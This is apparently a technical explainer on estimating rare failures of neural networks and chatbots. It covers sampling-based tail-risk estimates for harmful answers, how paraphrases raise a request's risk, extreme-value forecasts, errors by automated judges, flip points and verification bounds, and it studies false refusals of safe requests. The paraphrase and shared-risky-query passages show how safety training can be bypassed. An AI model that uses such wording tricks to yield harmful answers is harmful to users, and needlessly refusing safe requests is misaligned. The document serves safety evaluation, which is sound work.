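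To test rare events, they replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is a probability. They gave the calculation about as many operations as sampling would use for 5,695 inputs. With that many operations, sampling is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below about 1.8×10⁻⁴. The calculation had a relative error of less than 30% at probabilities 100 times smaller than that, and it was more accurate than every alternative they tried down to about 2×10⁻⁸, nearly 10,000 times smaller. It doesn't need to find an example of the event, so it can proceed even when the score is flat.

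### Why trained networks are harder

The calculation is accurate for wide random networks because their sums are nearly normal, but training can produce sums that are not. Suppose a unit adds ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z), where z is a standard normal variable. The result is |z|, which has an average of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.60. If a failure depended on this sum being negative, a calculation that used only the average and variance and assumed a normal distribution would give a failure probability of 9%, but the true probability is zero because |z| is never negative. In a wide random network, each sum contains hundreds of weakly related terms, and such effects largely cancel. Training chooses the weights for their combined effect, so it can build many such combinations. Massive activations are another departure from the random case, because a few values dominate the sums.

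Wu and colleagues saw a possible sign of this difficulty when they used their method to train a small network to imitate a random one, by reducing the calculated average error between the two. The training worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples, perhaps because the method's accuracy guarantees no longer hold once training has changed the weights. Earlier work they cite trained small models on MNIST by following averages and covariances through the layers, so some calculation is possible for trained networks, but without a comparable guarantee of accuracy.

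They propose separating a trained network's weights into a structured part, which training selected, and a part that still behaves randomly. They expect that finding the structured part will require a record of how the weights changed during training. With this record, they conjecture, calculation from the weights could match or exceed any other method of estimation, a claim they call bold. Describing the inputs would still be a problem, because the present method needs a formula for the input distribution, and nobody has one for the photographs or prompts that a deployed system receives.

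## From one harmful query to risk across unseen queries

In Wu and Hilton's tests, only the prompt was random. A deployed chatbot usually also samples its answers, so the same query may get a refusal one time and a harmful answer another. Let r be a query's risk, the probability that a sampled answer to it is harmful. The system's failure probability is then the average of r over the queries it receives.

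Systems with the same average risk can fail in very different ways. If every query has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, a tester can find one by repeating any query often enough. If one query in 10,000 always produces a harmful answer and the others never do, the average is the same, but a tester who repeats one of the others a million times will find nothing and has to try new queries instead.

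### Repeating the same query

Many safety tests sample only one answer, or a few, for each query. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much this misses. They took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public safety benchmark, and added no jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's safety training). Each of five safety-trained models answered every request once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at temperature 1. An automated judge, itself a language model, scored the answers from 0 to 1 in steps of a quarter, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful. The table gives the share of requests with at least one harmful answer:

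| Model | Greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A query with risk r produces at least one harmful answer in 10,000 with probability 1 − (1 − r)^10,000. This is 63% for a risk of 10⁻⁴ and 1% for a risk of 10⁻⁶, so the right-hand column is roughly the share of requests with a risk above 1 in 10,000. Llama-3.1-8B could reach 74% even if far fewer than 1% of its answers were harmful, so this percentage is not a failure rate. Comparing only greedy answers would also miss differences between models, since Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie at 1.6% there but differ by ten percentage points over 10,000 answers.

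Generating 10,000 answers per query takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, drawing the answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. Their estimates agreed with those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 10⁻⁴, whereas 500 plain samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time. The method also worked for estimating how often a model invents facts or flatters the user's opinions, and the gains were largest where the behaviour was rarest. It requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders cannot apply it to a closed commercial model.

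The smallest estimates are hard to check. Even ten harmful answers in 10,000 only narrow the true risk to between about 0.05% and 0.18%, with 95% confidence. Angell and colleagues limited the comparison to queries for which plain sampling found at least one harmful answer, so they did not confirm estimates far below 10⁻⁴. Such estimates may be too low if the unsafe version rarely gives the kind of harmful answer that the original model would give.

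### One request in many wordings

Angell and colleagues then had another language model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request. Grok-3 refused to paraphrase four of the requests, which left 309. The paraphrases often shifted the estimated risk by several orders of magnitude, even though they were not attempts to defeat the safety training. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate rose from 5×10⁻¹² for the original to 1.5×10⁻³ for the riskiest paraphrase, a factor of 300 million.

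A jump of this size doesn't require a large change in any one token's probability, because the changes multiply. If a paraphrase makes each of ten tokens seven times as likely, the whole answer becomes about 280 million times as likely.

The figure of 5×10⁻¹² is far too small to verify. Even 10,000 plain samples with no harmful answer would only show that the risk was below 3×10⁻⁴, a fifth of the paraphrase's estimated risk. But plain sampling supports the general finding. For 100 of the requests, Angell and colleagues sampled 100 answers to the original and 100 to the paraphrase with the highest estimated risk. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. Some of the paraphrases printed in the paper omit a detail or soften the stated intent, so part of the increase may come from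 changes to the request itself and not only to its wording.

The risk measured for one wording of a request is a poor guide to the risk across all its wordings. Suppose users choose equally often among 26 wordings, one of which produces a harmful answer with probability 1.5×10⁻³, while the rest almost never do. The average risk is about 5.8×10⁻⁵, so a million uses produce about 58 harmful answers. A tester who picks one wording at random will miss the dangerous one 25 times out of 26, and sampling more answers to the chosen wording won't reveal the risk of the others.

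### The riskiest of many queries

How risky will the worst query be among the next n? If the queries are independent draws from one distribution, the probability that none has a risk above a threshold τ is P(r ≤ τ) multiplied by itself n times. The probability that at least one does is therefore

P(max > τ) = 1 − P(r ≤ τ)ⁿ.

Suppose one query in 1,000 has a risk of 2%, the others have none, and τ is 1%. The chance of receiving at least one risky query is 9.5% among 100 queries, 63% among 1,000 and 99.3% among 5,000. But the average risk is 2×10⁻⁵, so if 1,000 queries are each answered once, there is only about a 2% chance of a harmful answer.

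Angell and colleagues estimate P(r ≤ τ) as the share of evaluation queries whose risk is at most τ. To test this estimate, they randomly assigned 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases to an evaluation set and the rest to a simulated deployment set. The forecasts from the evaluation set closely matched the shares in the deployment set at several thresholds.

However, they split the data by paraphrase rather than by request. The chance that none of a request's 25 paraphrases landed in the evaluation set is 0.7²⁵, or about 1 in 7,500, so almost certainly all 309 requests appeared in it. The test therefore supports forecasts for new wordings of familiar requests, but provides little evidence about forecasting the risk of unfamiliar requests, which is harder.

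Counting the share of evaluation queries at or below τ also fails when τ is higher than any risk in the evaluation set. If none of 1,000 evaluation queries exceeds τ, the estimated share is 100%, so the forecast probability that any of n new queries will exceed τ is zero, however large n is. Yet by the rule of three, up to 0.3% of queries could exceed τ. At 0.3%, 10,000 new queries would almost certainly include one that does. To forecast beyond the evaluation set, an engineer has to assume something about how the highest risk grows with the number of queries.

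### Extrapolating from the highest risks

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, propose such an assumption. They convert each risk r into a score,

ψ = −log(−log r),

and assume that, for the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls along a straight line as ψ rises. This comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. The largest of many random draws often follows approximately a Gumbel distribution, and the upper tail of that distribution has this shape. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set and extend it to rarer queries.

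In terms of risk, the line has a simple meaning. If the risk is 10⁻ᵏ, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies k by the same factor. Suppose an evaluation finds that one query in 100 has a risk of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has a risk of at least 10⁻⁶. The factor is then 6/8 = 0.75, which gives the forecasts in the last three rows:

| Share of queries with at least this risk | k | Risk |
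|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8 | 10⁻⁸ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.5 | 3×10⁻⁵ |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3.4 | 4×10⁻⁴ |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.5 | 3×10⁻³ |

The forecast is sensitive to the top scores. If the second measured risk were 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁶, the factor would be 0.625 and the forecast for one query in 100,000 would be 1.1%, 26 times the original forecast. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces but does not remove this sensitivity.

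To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For four Claude models, they measured the probability that each query would produce one particular harmful sentence. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal curve to all the scores.

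The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. Since 72% of the forecasts were off by at most one order, the rest must have been off by more than three on average, a factor of over 1,000. Larger evaluation sets reduced the average error from 2.0 orders with 100 queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

The probability of one fixed sentence is a poor measure of harm, because a model can give the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues instead sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. The average forecast error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the highest risk in the evaluation set would not grow. The error was low partly because the task was easier, since the risks were larger and a true risk of 0.3 can be overestimated by at most a factor of 3.3. Angell and colleagues suggest using their estimates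 of r in place of such proxies, but their test on held-out paraphrases did not extrapolate a fitted tail.

### Unseen failure regions and changing users

The forecasts were less accurate for real user prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to prompts that users had sent to chatbots and that were labeled toxic in a dataset. They measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for a set of 2,050, only eight times as many.

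The score may not follow a straight line as rarity increases. The forecast is too low if the score grows faster than the line, and too high if it grows more slowly. Schwarzer and Niekum also show that random variation in the ten highest scores usually raises the forecast. This may be why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low in fewer than half of the cases.

A failure region that the evaluation set never reaches is a more serious problem. Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of one prompt in 100 million that makes a chatbot likely to comply with a request it should refuse. An evaluation with a million prompts has a 99% chance of including no such prompt, while a deployment with ten billion would include about 100. Two models that differ only in whether they have this weakness would almost certainly get the same evaluation scores, so any method that uses only those scores would give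 them the same forecast.

Such cases are plausible because stable regions have abrupt edges. Risk may not rise gradually from ordinary queries to dangerous ones, so a smooth tail in the evaluation data does not show that the tail stays smooth beyond that data.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They fine-tune it so that its highest risks lie close to the line. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error on new inputs by factors of 14 to 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced this error by a median factor of 3.3 for one small model. The training can correct only the errors it measures, so it gives no assurance about kinds of input missing from the training set.

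People can also make a forecast wrong by changing what they ask. Suppose one query in a million has a 50% chance of producing a harmful answer. The chance that 10,000 independent queries include one of these is about 1%. If a user discovers such a query and shares it until it makes up 1% of all queries, the next 10,000 will include about 100 copies and produce about 50 harmful answers. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study such shifts and that adversaries may adapt to the model.

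A single user who rephrases a request after every refusal also breaks the assumption of independence, because each new query depends on the last answer. Dependence can raise or lower the chance of meeting a risky query. Suppose one query in 1,000 is risky, as in the earlier example, but 1,000 queries arrive as ten groups of 100 identical ones. The chance of meeting a risky query falls from 63% to 1%, but any risky query that does arrive appears 100 times.

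### Errors by automated judges

When Angell and colleagues estimate the risk of a query, they are in fact estimating the probability that the judge flags an answer. Suppose a share θ of answers is harmful, and the judge catches a share s of the harmful answers and correctly clears a share c of the harmless ones. The expected share of flagged answers is

sθ + (1 − c)(1 − θ).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula for judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect, and it applies equally to harm. With s = 0.9, c = 0.99 and a true harm rate of 10⁻⁴, the judge flags 1.01% of answers. That is about 100 times the true rate, and 99% of the flags are false alarms.

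If s and c are known, solving the formula for θ removes the bias:

θ = (share flagged + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

People have to label a sample of answers to estimate s and c. This can be practical for common outcomes. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a judge approves 30% of answers and about 200 labels narrow the uncertainty to ten percentage points. Rare harm requires far more labels. In the example above, 10,000 labelled harmless answers would give c a standard error of 0.001, which leaves a standard error of 0.0011 in θ, eleven times the true harm rate. Reducing this to a tenth of the true rate would take about 125 million labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when s + c is close to 1, meaning the judge is barely better than chance.

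False alarms matter most when testers sample many answers and count a query as harmful after a single flag. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of the queries in Angell and colleagues' repeated-sampling test, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. The result of 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge made false alarms less often than this on that model's answers. If its false-alarm rate was the same for every query, it could have been at most about 2 in 100,000. The rate may have been higher for the other models.

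*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives reason to expect such differences. Its researchers collected 6,642 answers flagged by StrongREJECT, the judge Angell and colleagues used for harmful requests. People rated only 1,437 of them, or 22%, as harmful. (The paper swaps the two percentages, but its description of the ratings matches its counts.) Many of these answers came from deliberate attacks, some with up to 10,000 attempts per request, so the judge may do better on plain requests. When the researchers tested four other judges on equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, average accuracy was only slightly above half, and it varied with the attack and the model. Using several judges did not solve the problem, because for some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong rating.

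Judges can also miss harm. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge of customer-transaction agents detected only about a fifth of the known types of defect. If such a judge caught a fifth of all defects and raised no false alarms, a flagged rate of 10% would imply a true rate of 50%. The paper presents this as a rough illustration, because the share of defect types a judge detects can differ from the share of occurrences it detects. A flagged rate near zero from such a judge would provide almost no information about the true rate.

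The errors also depend on the kind of answer. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) finds that language models prompted to act as judges overrate replies that agree to help but provide no content. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), judges recognise explicit violence better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. A correction calculated for one kind of harm may therefore be wrong for another.

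Forecasts of the worst query are especially vulnerable to such uneven errors because they depend on the highest measured risks. Suppose one query in 1,000 leads to a harmless style of answer that the judge always flags. Its measured risk is 100%, and a set of 1,000 queries has a 63% chance of containing at least one such query. Testing more queries raises that chance, and only a person who reads the flagged answers would discover the error.

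## What sensitivity analysis reveals and what it misses

Sensitivity analysis measures how the output responds when the input varies. It looks for the input changes that cause failures, which a failure probability does not identify. Local sensitivity is how much the output changes when a particular input is changed slightly. Global sensitivity is the share of the output's variation, over a whole input distribution, that each input factor accounts for. A non-linear boundary can make either measure misleading.

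### Estimating the distance from the gradient

The simplest local method treats the score near x as linear and estimates the boundary distance as |F(x)| / ||∇F(x)||, the formula introduced with linear classifiers. This first-order estimate is exact for a linear score, but a curved score can make it useless. The score F(x) = tanh(5(x − 1)) has a single boundary, at x = 1. At x = 0, F is −0.9999 and its slope is only 0.00091, so the estimate is about 1,100 although the boundary is 1 away. The estimate is reasonable only very close to the boundary:

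| True distance | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 1,101 |

The true distance divided by the estimate equals the gradient's length at the input divided by the average slope along the shortest path to the boundary. The estimate is therefore too large when the score is flatter around the input than along that path, and too small when it is steeper. Training often flattens the score around the input.

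The second kind of error also occurs. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, trained a network with 12 hidden layers to distinguish ships from planes in CIFAR-10, then compared the estimate with the closest boundary points they could find. The estimate was too small by a factor of about 2 for images within 0.01 of the boundary, and by a factor of 20 or more for some images farther away. For those farther images, the gradient at the image was at least 20 times the average slope. The network used smooth S-shaped units and took 200 summary coefficients per image instead of pixels, so the result may not carry over to ordinary ReLU networks. But together with the tanh example, it means an engineer cannot assume the direction of the error.

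### Searching for the boundary itself

DeepFool improves on a single estimate by recalculating the gradient after each step. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that with two classes this is a form of Newton's method for solving equations. Newton's method can overshoot badly where a function is flat. In the tanh example, the first step goes from x = 0 to x = 1,101. The label has changed, so DeepFool stops and returns a distance 1,101 times too large.

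Bisection corrects this. It tests the midpoint between two inputs with different labels, keeps the half whose ends have different labels, and repeats. About 20 halvings of the interval from 0 to 1,101 locate the boundary to within about 0.001. But bisection finds only one crossing, and others may be closer to the starting point. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found that most lines between two images crossed the boundary at most once, but multiple crossings were more common between test images than between training images.

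To find the closest boundary point directly, they solve an optimisation problem:

minimise ||x̂ − x|| subject to F(x̂) = 0.

A flip point is any point x̂ on the decision boundary. With more than two classes, no other class may score higher at x̂ than the two that tie. Unlike DeepFool, which stops as soon as the label changes, the search for a flip point can continue along the boundary towards one closer to the input x.

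Following the gradient's direction at the image until the label changes takes less computation. In the ship-and-plane network, the distance this gave averaged 1.06 times the shortest one found, although for 7% of the images the path left the range of valid pixel values before it reached the boundary. The gradient's direction was thus much more useful than the distance calculated from its length, though it was less accurate for images farther from the boundary.

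Common attacks can also overstate the distance to the decision boundary, because many of them search for a confident wrong label instead of the nearest change of label. For one image of a ship, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found the closest flip point 0.178 away, while an attack that could move the image by up to 0.5 returned an image 0.494 away. The attack's direction was only 12.7 degrees from the direction to the closest flip point, and its path crossed the boundary well before reaching the returned image.

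Sometimes a tester wants realistic inputs near a boundary, not the distance from a particular image to it. In *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Karimi, Derr and Tang (2019) train one network to alter real images slightly so that the classifier changes their label, and a second to alter those images again so that the original label returns. They then use bisection between the two altered versions of each image to find one for which the classifier gives the two classes almost equal probabilities.

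### Why a search can stop too soon

The optimisation problem can have several local optima. In the exclusive-or network with a cut-off of one half, the closest boundary point to (0.5, 0.4) is (0.3, 0.2), at a distance of 0.28. The point (0.8, 0.7), on the other boundary line, is 0.42 away. Every nearby point on that line is farther from (0.5, 0.4), so a search that reaches (0.8, 0.7) and makes only small moves will stop there.

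Gradients that are very large or close to zero also give the search poor information about where to go next. *Interpreting Machine Learning Models and Application of Homotopy Methods* (Yousefzadeh, 2019) deals with this by first altering the network so that the input lies on the boundary and the gradients are moderate. The method then changes the network back in up to ten stages, starting each stage's search from the previous flip point.

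He tested the staged search on 1,000 people from a US income dataset with both numerical and categorical features. For nearly 60% of them, standard solvers found almost the same distance. For most of the others, the standard solvers' distance was larger, by a factor of up to about 7, and in 1.4% of cases they found no flip point at all. The staged search took an average of 9 seconds per person, compared with 0.33 seconds for the standard solvers. It occasionally found a slightly more distant point than they did, so its answers may not be the closest either. On the simpler ship-and-plane network, the different solvers almost always agreed, which is reassuring, but a closer point could still exist.

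### What flip points revealed in audits

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2020), in *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries*, searched for flip points in networks trained on credit and income records. One network used 20 features to label credit applicants as good or bad risks. For one applicant labelled a bad risk, no change to a single feature altered the label, but changes to 29 of the 190 possible pairs of features did. Someone who varied one feature at a time would have concluded that nothing could change the decision. This alone does not show that the features interact, because even in a linear model, changing two features can alter the label when each has too limited a range to do so alone.

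Another network predicted whether credit-card customers would default, with 81.8% accuracy on test data. It predicted default for a woman with a current bill of $3,913. With her other inputs held fixed, that bill would have to fall to −$2,310,000 before the prediction changed. The training data contained no customers who owed nothing, and the network had not learned that such customers can't default, a fault that the test accuracy did not reveal.

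A feature can influence where a network's decision boundary lies even if changing that feature barely moves the score near a particular input. The income network gave a 25-year-old Black man a 99.89% probability of earning no more than $50,000, and changing his race moved that probability by at most 0.07 percentage points. The auditors then held his education at 11th grade and looked for the closest flip point. That point had an age of 41.9 with his race unchanged, but changing his race to Asian lowered the age to 32.4 and reduced the extra working hours required. Race therefore seemed to affect where the boundary lay, although some of the difference could be search error because neither search was guaranteed to find the closest point.

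Flip points can also help change a boundary. The auditors removed 70% of the younger customers from the credit-card training data, which made age the third most influential feature in changing the network's predictions. They then added flip points that differed in age from the original customers, gave them the same labels as those customers, and retrained the network. Age dropped to eleventh, and test accuracy stayed at about 81%.

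The distance to the closest flip point may identify doubtful predictions better than the network's confidence score. In a breast-cancer classifier, Yousefzadeh found that this distance averaged 0.022 for mistakes on test data and 0.103 for correct answers, while every mistake had a confidence score of at least 97.4%. There were only about six mistakes, but the same pattern appeared in two networks trained on MNIST, which made hundreds. The approach would still miss errors far from any boundary, such as unrecognisable images labelled with high confidence. The distances also depend on how the auditor scales the features, such as how many dollars of debt count as much as one year of age.

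*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) uses a first-order formula to derive an upper bound on how much rewording a prompt can change the log probability of a language model's next token. The formula treats this log probability as a smooth function of the model's internal activations and uses its gradient. The bound correlates strongly with an existing measure of prompt sensitivity, so it may help to rank prompts. But the formula covers only the linear part of the change, and a paraphrase that crosses into another stable region could have a much larger effect.

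### Sobol indices

Global methods start from a distribution of inputs. Suppose the output Y depends on independent factors X₁, …, X_k. The first-order Sobol index of factor i is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y given Xᵢ]) / Var(Y).

To calculate it, fix Xᵢ at one value, average Y over all the other factors, and see how much this average varies as Xᵢ changes. The total index is

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y given all factors except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y).

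Total-order sensitivity analysis fixes every factor except Xᵢ, measures how much the output Y still varies, and averages the result over the values of the other factors. This average includes every effect Xᵢ has in combination with other factors.

For a linear score, the two are equal. If F = 3x₁ + 4x₂ and both inputs have the same variance, the index is 9/25 = 0.36 for x₁ and 16/25 = 0.64 for x₂.

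Exclusive-or is the opposite extreme. Let both inputs be fair coin flips, so the output Y has an average of ½ and a variance of ¼. Fixing x₁ at either 0 or 1 leaves the average at ½, so S₁ = 0. But once x₂ is fixed, x₁ determines the output, which still has a variance of ¼, so T₁ = 1. The same holds for x₂. Both first-order indices are therefore zero, even though changing either input always changes the output.

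The indices depend on the input distribution as well as the function. If each input is 1 a tenth of the time, exclusive-or has first-order indices of 0.39 and total indices of 0.61.

### The cost of measuring rare failures

To estimate the indices, an engineer can draw two independent sets of N inputs, A and B, and then, for each of the k factors, make a copy of A with that factor's values taken from B. Running the model on all k + 2 sets takes N(k + 2) runs. A factor's total index is approximately the average squared difference between the outputs for A and for its modified copy, divided by twice the variance of Y. With N = 1,000, four factors take 6,000 runs, while treating each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image as a factor would take about 3.1 million.

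These numbers are manageable when Y varies a lot from run to run. But if Y is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and the failure probability is 10⁻⁶, there is at least a 99.4% chance that none of the 6,000 runs fails. Every difference and the estimated variance are then zero, so the index is zero divided by zero.

With more runs, only pairs in which exactly one of the two inputs fails contribute to the estimate. The expected number of such pairs is about 2NpTᵢ, where p is the failure probability. A relative error of about 10% requires about 100 of these pairs. If p = 10⁻⁶, that means N = 50 million when Tᵢ = 1 and 500 million when Tᵢ = 0.1. Even then, the first-order indices may be uninformative. In the earlier two-word example, the model fails only when both words are "red", which each is with probability 0.001. Each word has a first-order index of 0.001 and a total index of 0.999.

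An engineer could use the score gap as Y instead, because it varies on every run. The indices would then rank the factors that move the score in general, which may not be the ones that push it across the boundary.

### Which factors cause false refusals

A false refusal occurs when a language model declines a safe request. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how false refusals vary across 16 open-weight models, three tasks, nine prompt wordings and 15 personas. A persona is an instruction to answer as a particular kind of person would, such as a Muslim person or a woman. The tasks were to judge whether one sentence follows from another, how polite a text is and how offensive a text is.

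Testing every combination of persona and wording would have taken 135 prompts per text. The study instead used ten combinations drawn at random, which produced 127,010 prompts for each model. A program counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", so it may have missed some refusals.

The paper's global measure compares the overall distribution of outcomes with the distribution when one factor is fixed. Because there are only two possible outcomes, the measure depends on how far fixing that factor moves the refusal rate on average. The model had the most influence, followed by the task, the persona and the wording. Based on the paper's refusal rates, fixing the model moves the rate by about 10 percentage points on average, and fixing the task moves it by about 5. Llama2-13B refused 87% of the offensiveness prompts, while Qwen2.5-32B refused none.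 Average refusal rates by persona ranged from 4.2% for an able-bodied person to 14.7% for a Black person.

These figures depend heavily on which models were sampled. Without the two Llama 2 models, fixing the model still has the largest effect, but it moves the refusal rate by only about 3 points, and fixing the task moves it by about 2.

The measure also fixes only one factor at a time, so it would give both inputs of exclusive-or an index of zero. It can therefore understate the influence of prompt wording, which ranks lowest across the whole study. On the offensiveness task, Qwen1.5-32B refused 52% of the prompts that allowed an open-ended answer. Its average over all wordings was 17.3%, so it refused almost none of the prompts that asked for only a label. It also refused nothing when the prompt contained no persona. For this model and task, refusals seem to have required both a persona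 and a prompt that allowed an open-ended answer. A developer could have removed nearly all of this model's false refusals by changing the wording.

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier work may have overestimated the effect of personas. That is plausible for an average over many models, but the ranking does not rule out a large effect in a particular model. A logistic regression supported the same ranking, but it added separate contributions from the four factors, so it could not detect a persona effect that depends on the model either.

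### Separating wording from difficulty

Researchers can include such combinations by measuring the effect of wording within each question. *Brittlebench* (2026) splits the variance in whether a language model answers correctly into three parts: differences in difficulty between questions, between wordings of the same question, and between repeated runs of the same prompt. Suppose a model solves question 1 only with wording A and question 2 only with wording B. Both wordings have an average accuracy of 50%, so the first-order index of wording is zero. The *Brittlebench* method still attributes all the variance to wording, because changing the wording changes the result on each question. The paper's main results combine the second and third parts, so the paper treats their sum as an upper limit on the effect of wording.

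*Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) separates variation caused by surface wording from variation caused by real changes in what the user wants. A model should respond only to the real changes. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.2 reduced the random part of the variation in every model tested, especially the smaller ones. The larger Llama and Gemma models appeared more sensitive to surface wording than the smaller Llama models, but this comparison used only 25 questions.

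Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about model size in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*. They measured interactions, the joint effects of groups of input variables, in 50 open models. Sensitivity was lower in larger models, models with supervised fine-tuning, dense models (which use all their weights for every token) and models given worked examples in the prompt. The two results may not conflict, because this study measured changes in interactions instead of changes in the answer. It found that a small change to a prompt could severely disturb the interactions without changing the output. A test that compares only answers would not detect this, though it is unclear how often such a disturbance precedes a wrong answer.

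Sobol's method can also rank parts of a model instead of parts of its input. *Beyond Importance* (2026) applies it to the components of transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

### From influence to failure probability

Global sensitivity indices can rank influential factors, but they don't measure how often a system fails. If one factor alone determines whether an output is a failure, its first-order and total indices are both 1, whether the failure probability is 10% or one in a billion.

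A factor that ranks low can still be worth testing when failures are serious. Suppose a model fails on 10% of topics whatever the wording, and one wording in 10,000 makes it fail on every topic. The total index of wording is about 0.001, so an engineer might decide to test only one wording. In a billion uses, the rare wording would cause about 90,000 failures that this test would miss.

Local searches are better at finding individual inputs near a boundary. A person can inspect the flip point that a search finds, and its distance from the original input is an upper limit on the distance to the nearest boundary. To turn that distance into a failure probability, an engineer still needs to know how inputs vary in use, how the boundary bends and whether there are other failure regions.

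However, a flip point can make the probability easier to measure. If the noise is normal and the boundary is flat and 4.75 standard deviations away, only about one random draw in a million crosses it. If the engineer centres the draws on the closest flip point instead, about half of them cross, and importance sampling can correct for the shift. This accurately estimates the probability of landing in the failure region the search found, but the draws rarely reach a separate region on the other side of the input.

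## Guaranteed limits on how much the output can change

A flip point proves that the decision boundary is no farther from the input than that point, but a closer boundary point may exist. To rule that out, an engineer needs a limit on how much the output can change that holds for every input change up to some size, including changes nobody has tried.

### Lipschitz limits

A Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on how much a function's output can change per unit change of its input. If K is such a limit for the score gap F, then

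|F(x + r) − F(x)| ≤ K||r||

for every input x and every change r. The label can change only if the gap reaches zero, so r must be at least F(x)/K long. With a gap of 10 and K = 20, no change shorter than 0.5 can alter the label.

This radius resembles the gradient estimate of the boundary distance, but it uses the steepest slope anywhere instead of the slope at the input, so it never exceeds the true distance, though it can be much smaller. The straight score F = 10t has K = 10, so an input at t = 1 gets a radius of 1, which is exact. The flat-then-steep score F = 10·tanh(10t) has the same gap at t = 1 but a steepest slope of 100, so the guaranteed radius is only 0.1. Training that concentrates the slope near the boundary weakens this kind of guarantee even if the boundary doesn't move.

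An engineer can find K for a network by multiplying the limits for its layers. A ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers, so only the weights can. The norm of a layer's weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Ten layers of norm 2 can therefore enlarge a difference by a factor of at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

Some networks reach that limit. Each copy of the tent map at most doubles a difference, and ten copies multiply small differences by 1,024. But in most networks, consecutive layers stretch different directions the most. Suppose the odd-numbered layers of a ten-layer network double the first coordinate and halve the second, while the even-numbered layers do the reverse. Every layer has norm 2, so the product of the norms is still 1,024, but the stretching cancels out in each pair of layers and the whole network never enlarges a difference.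 If the score is the first output and equals 10, the guaranteed radius is 0.0098, while the true distance to the decision boundary is 10.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that limits for a whole network tend to be very loose when the network is expressive. A limit that holds only near one input would be tighter, but they say that computing it exactly is intractable for general networks.

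### Proof by cases

Formal verification uses more of the network's structure. It tries to prove that every input in a set gets the same label, such as all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε. The exclusive-or network with a cut-off of one half is small enough to verify by hand. If both inputs range from 0.4 to 0.6, their sum s ranges from 0.8 to 1.2.

1. Bound each unit. The first unit is always on, and h₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The second unit's weighted sum lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so the unit may be on or off, and h₂ lies between 0 and 0.2.
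2. Bound the score. Since y = h₁ − 2h₂, these limits imply only that y is at least 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. F could then be as low as −0.1, which proves nothing.
3. Split the undecided unit into two cases. If it is off, y = s, which is at least 0.8. If it is on, y = 2 − s, which is also at least 0.8. F is at least 0.3 in both cases, so the label cannot change.

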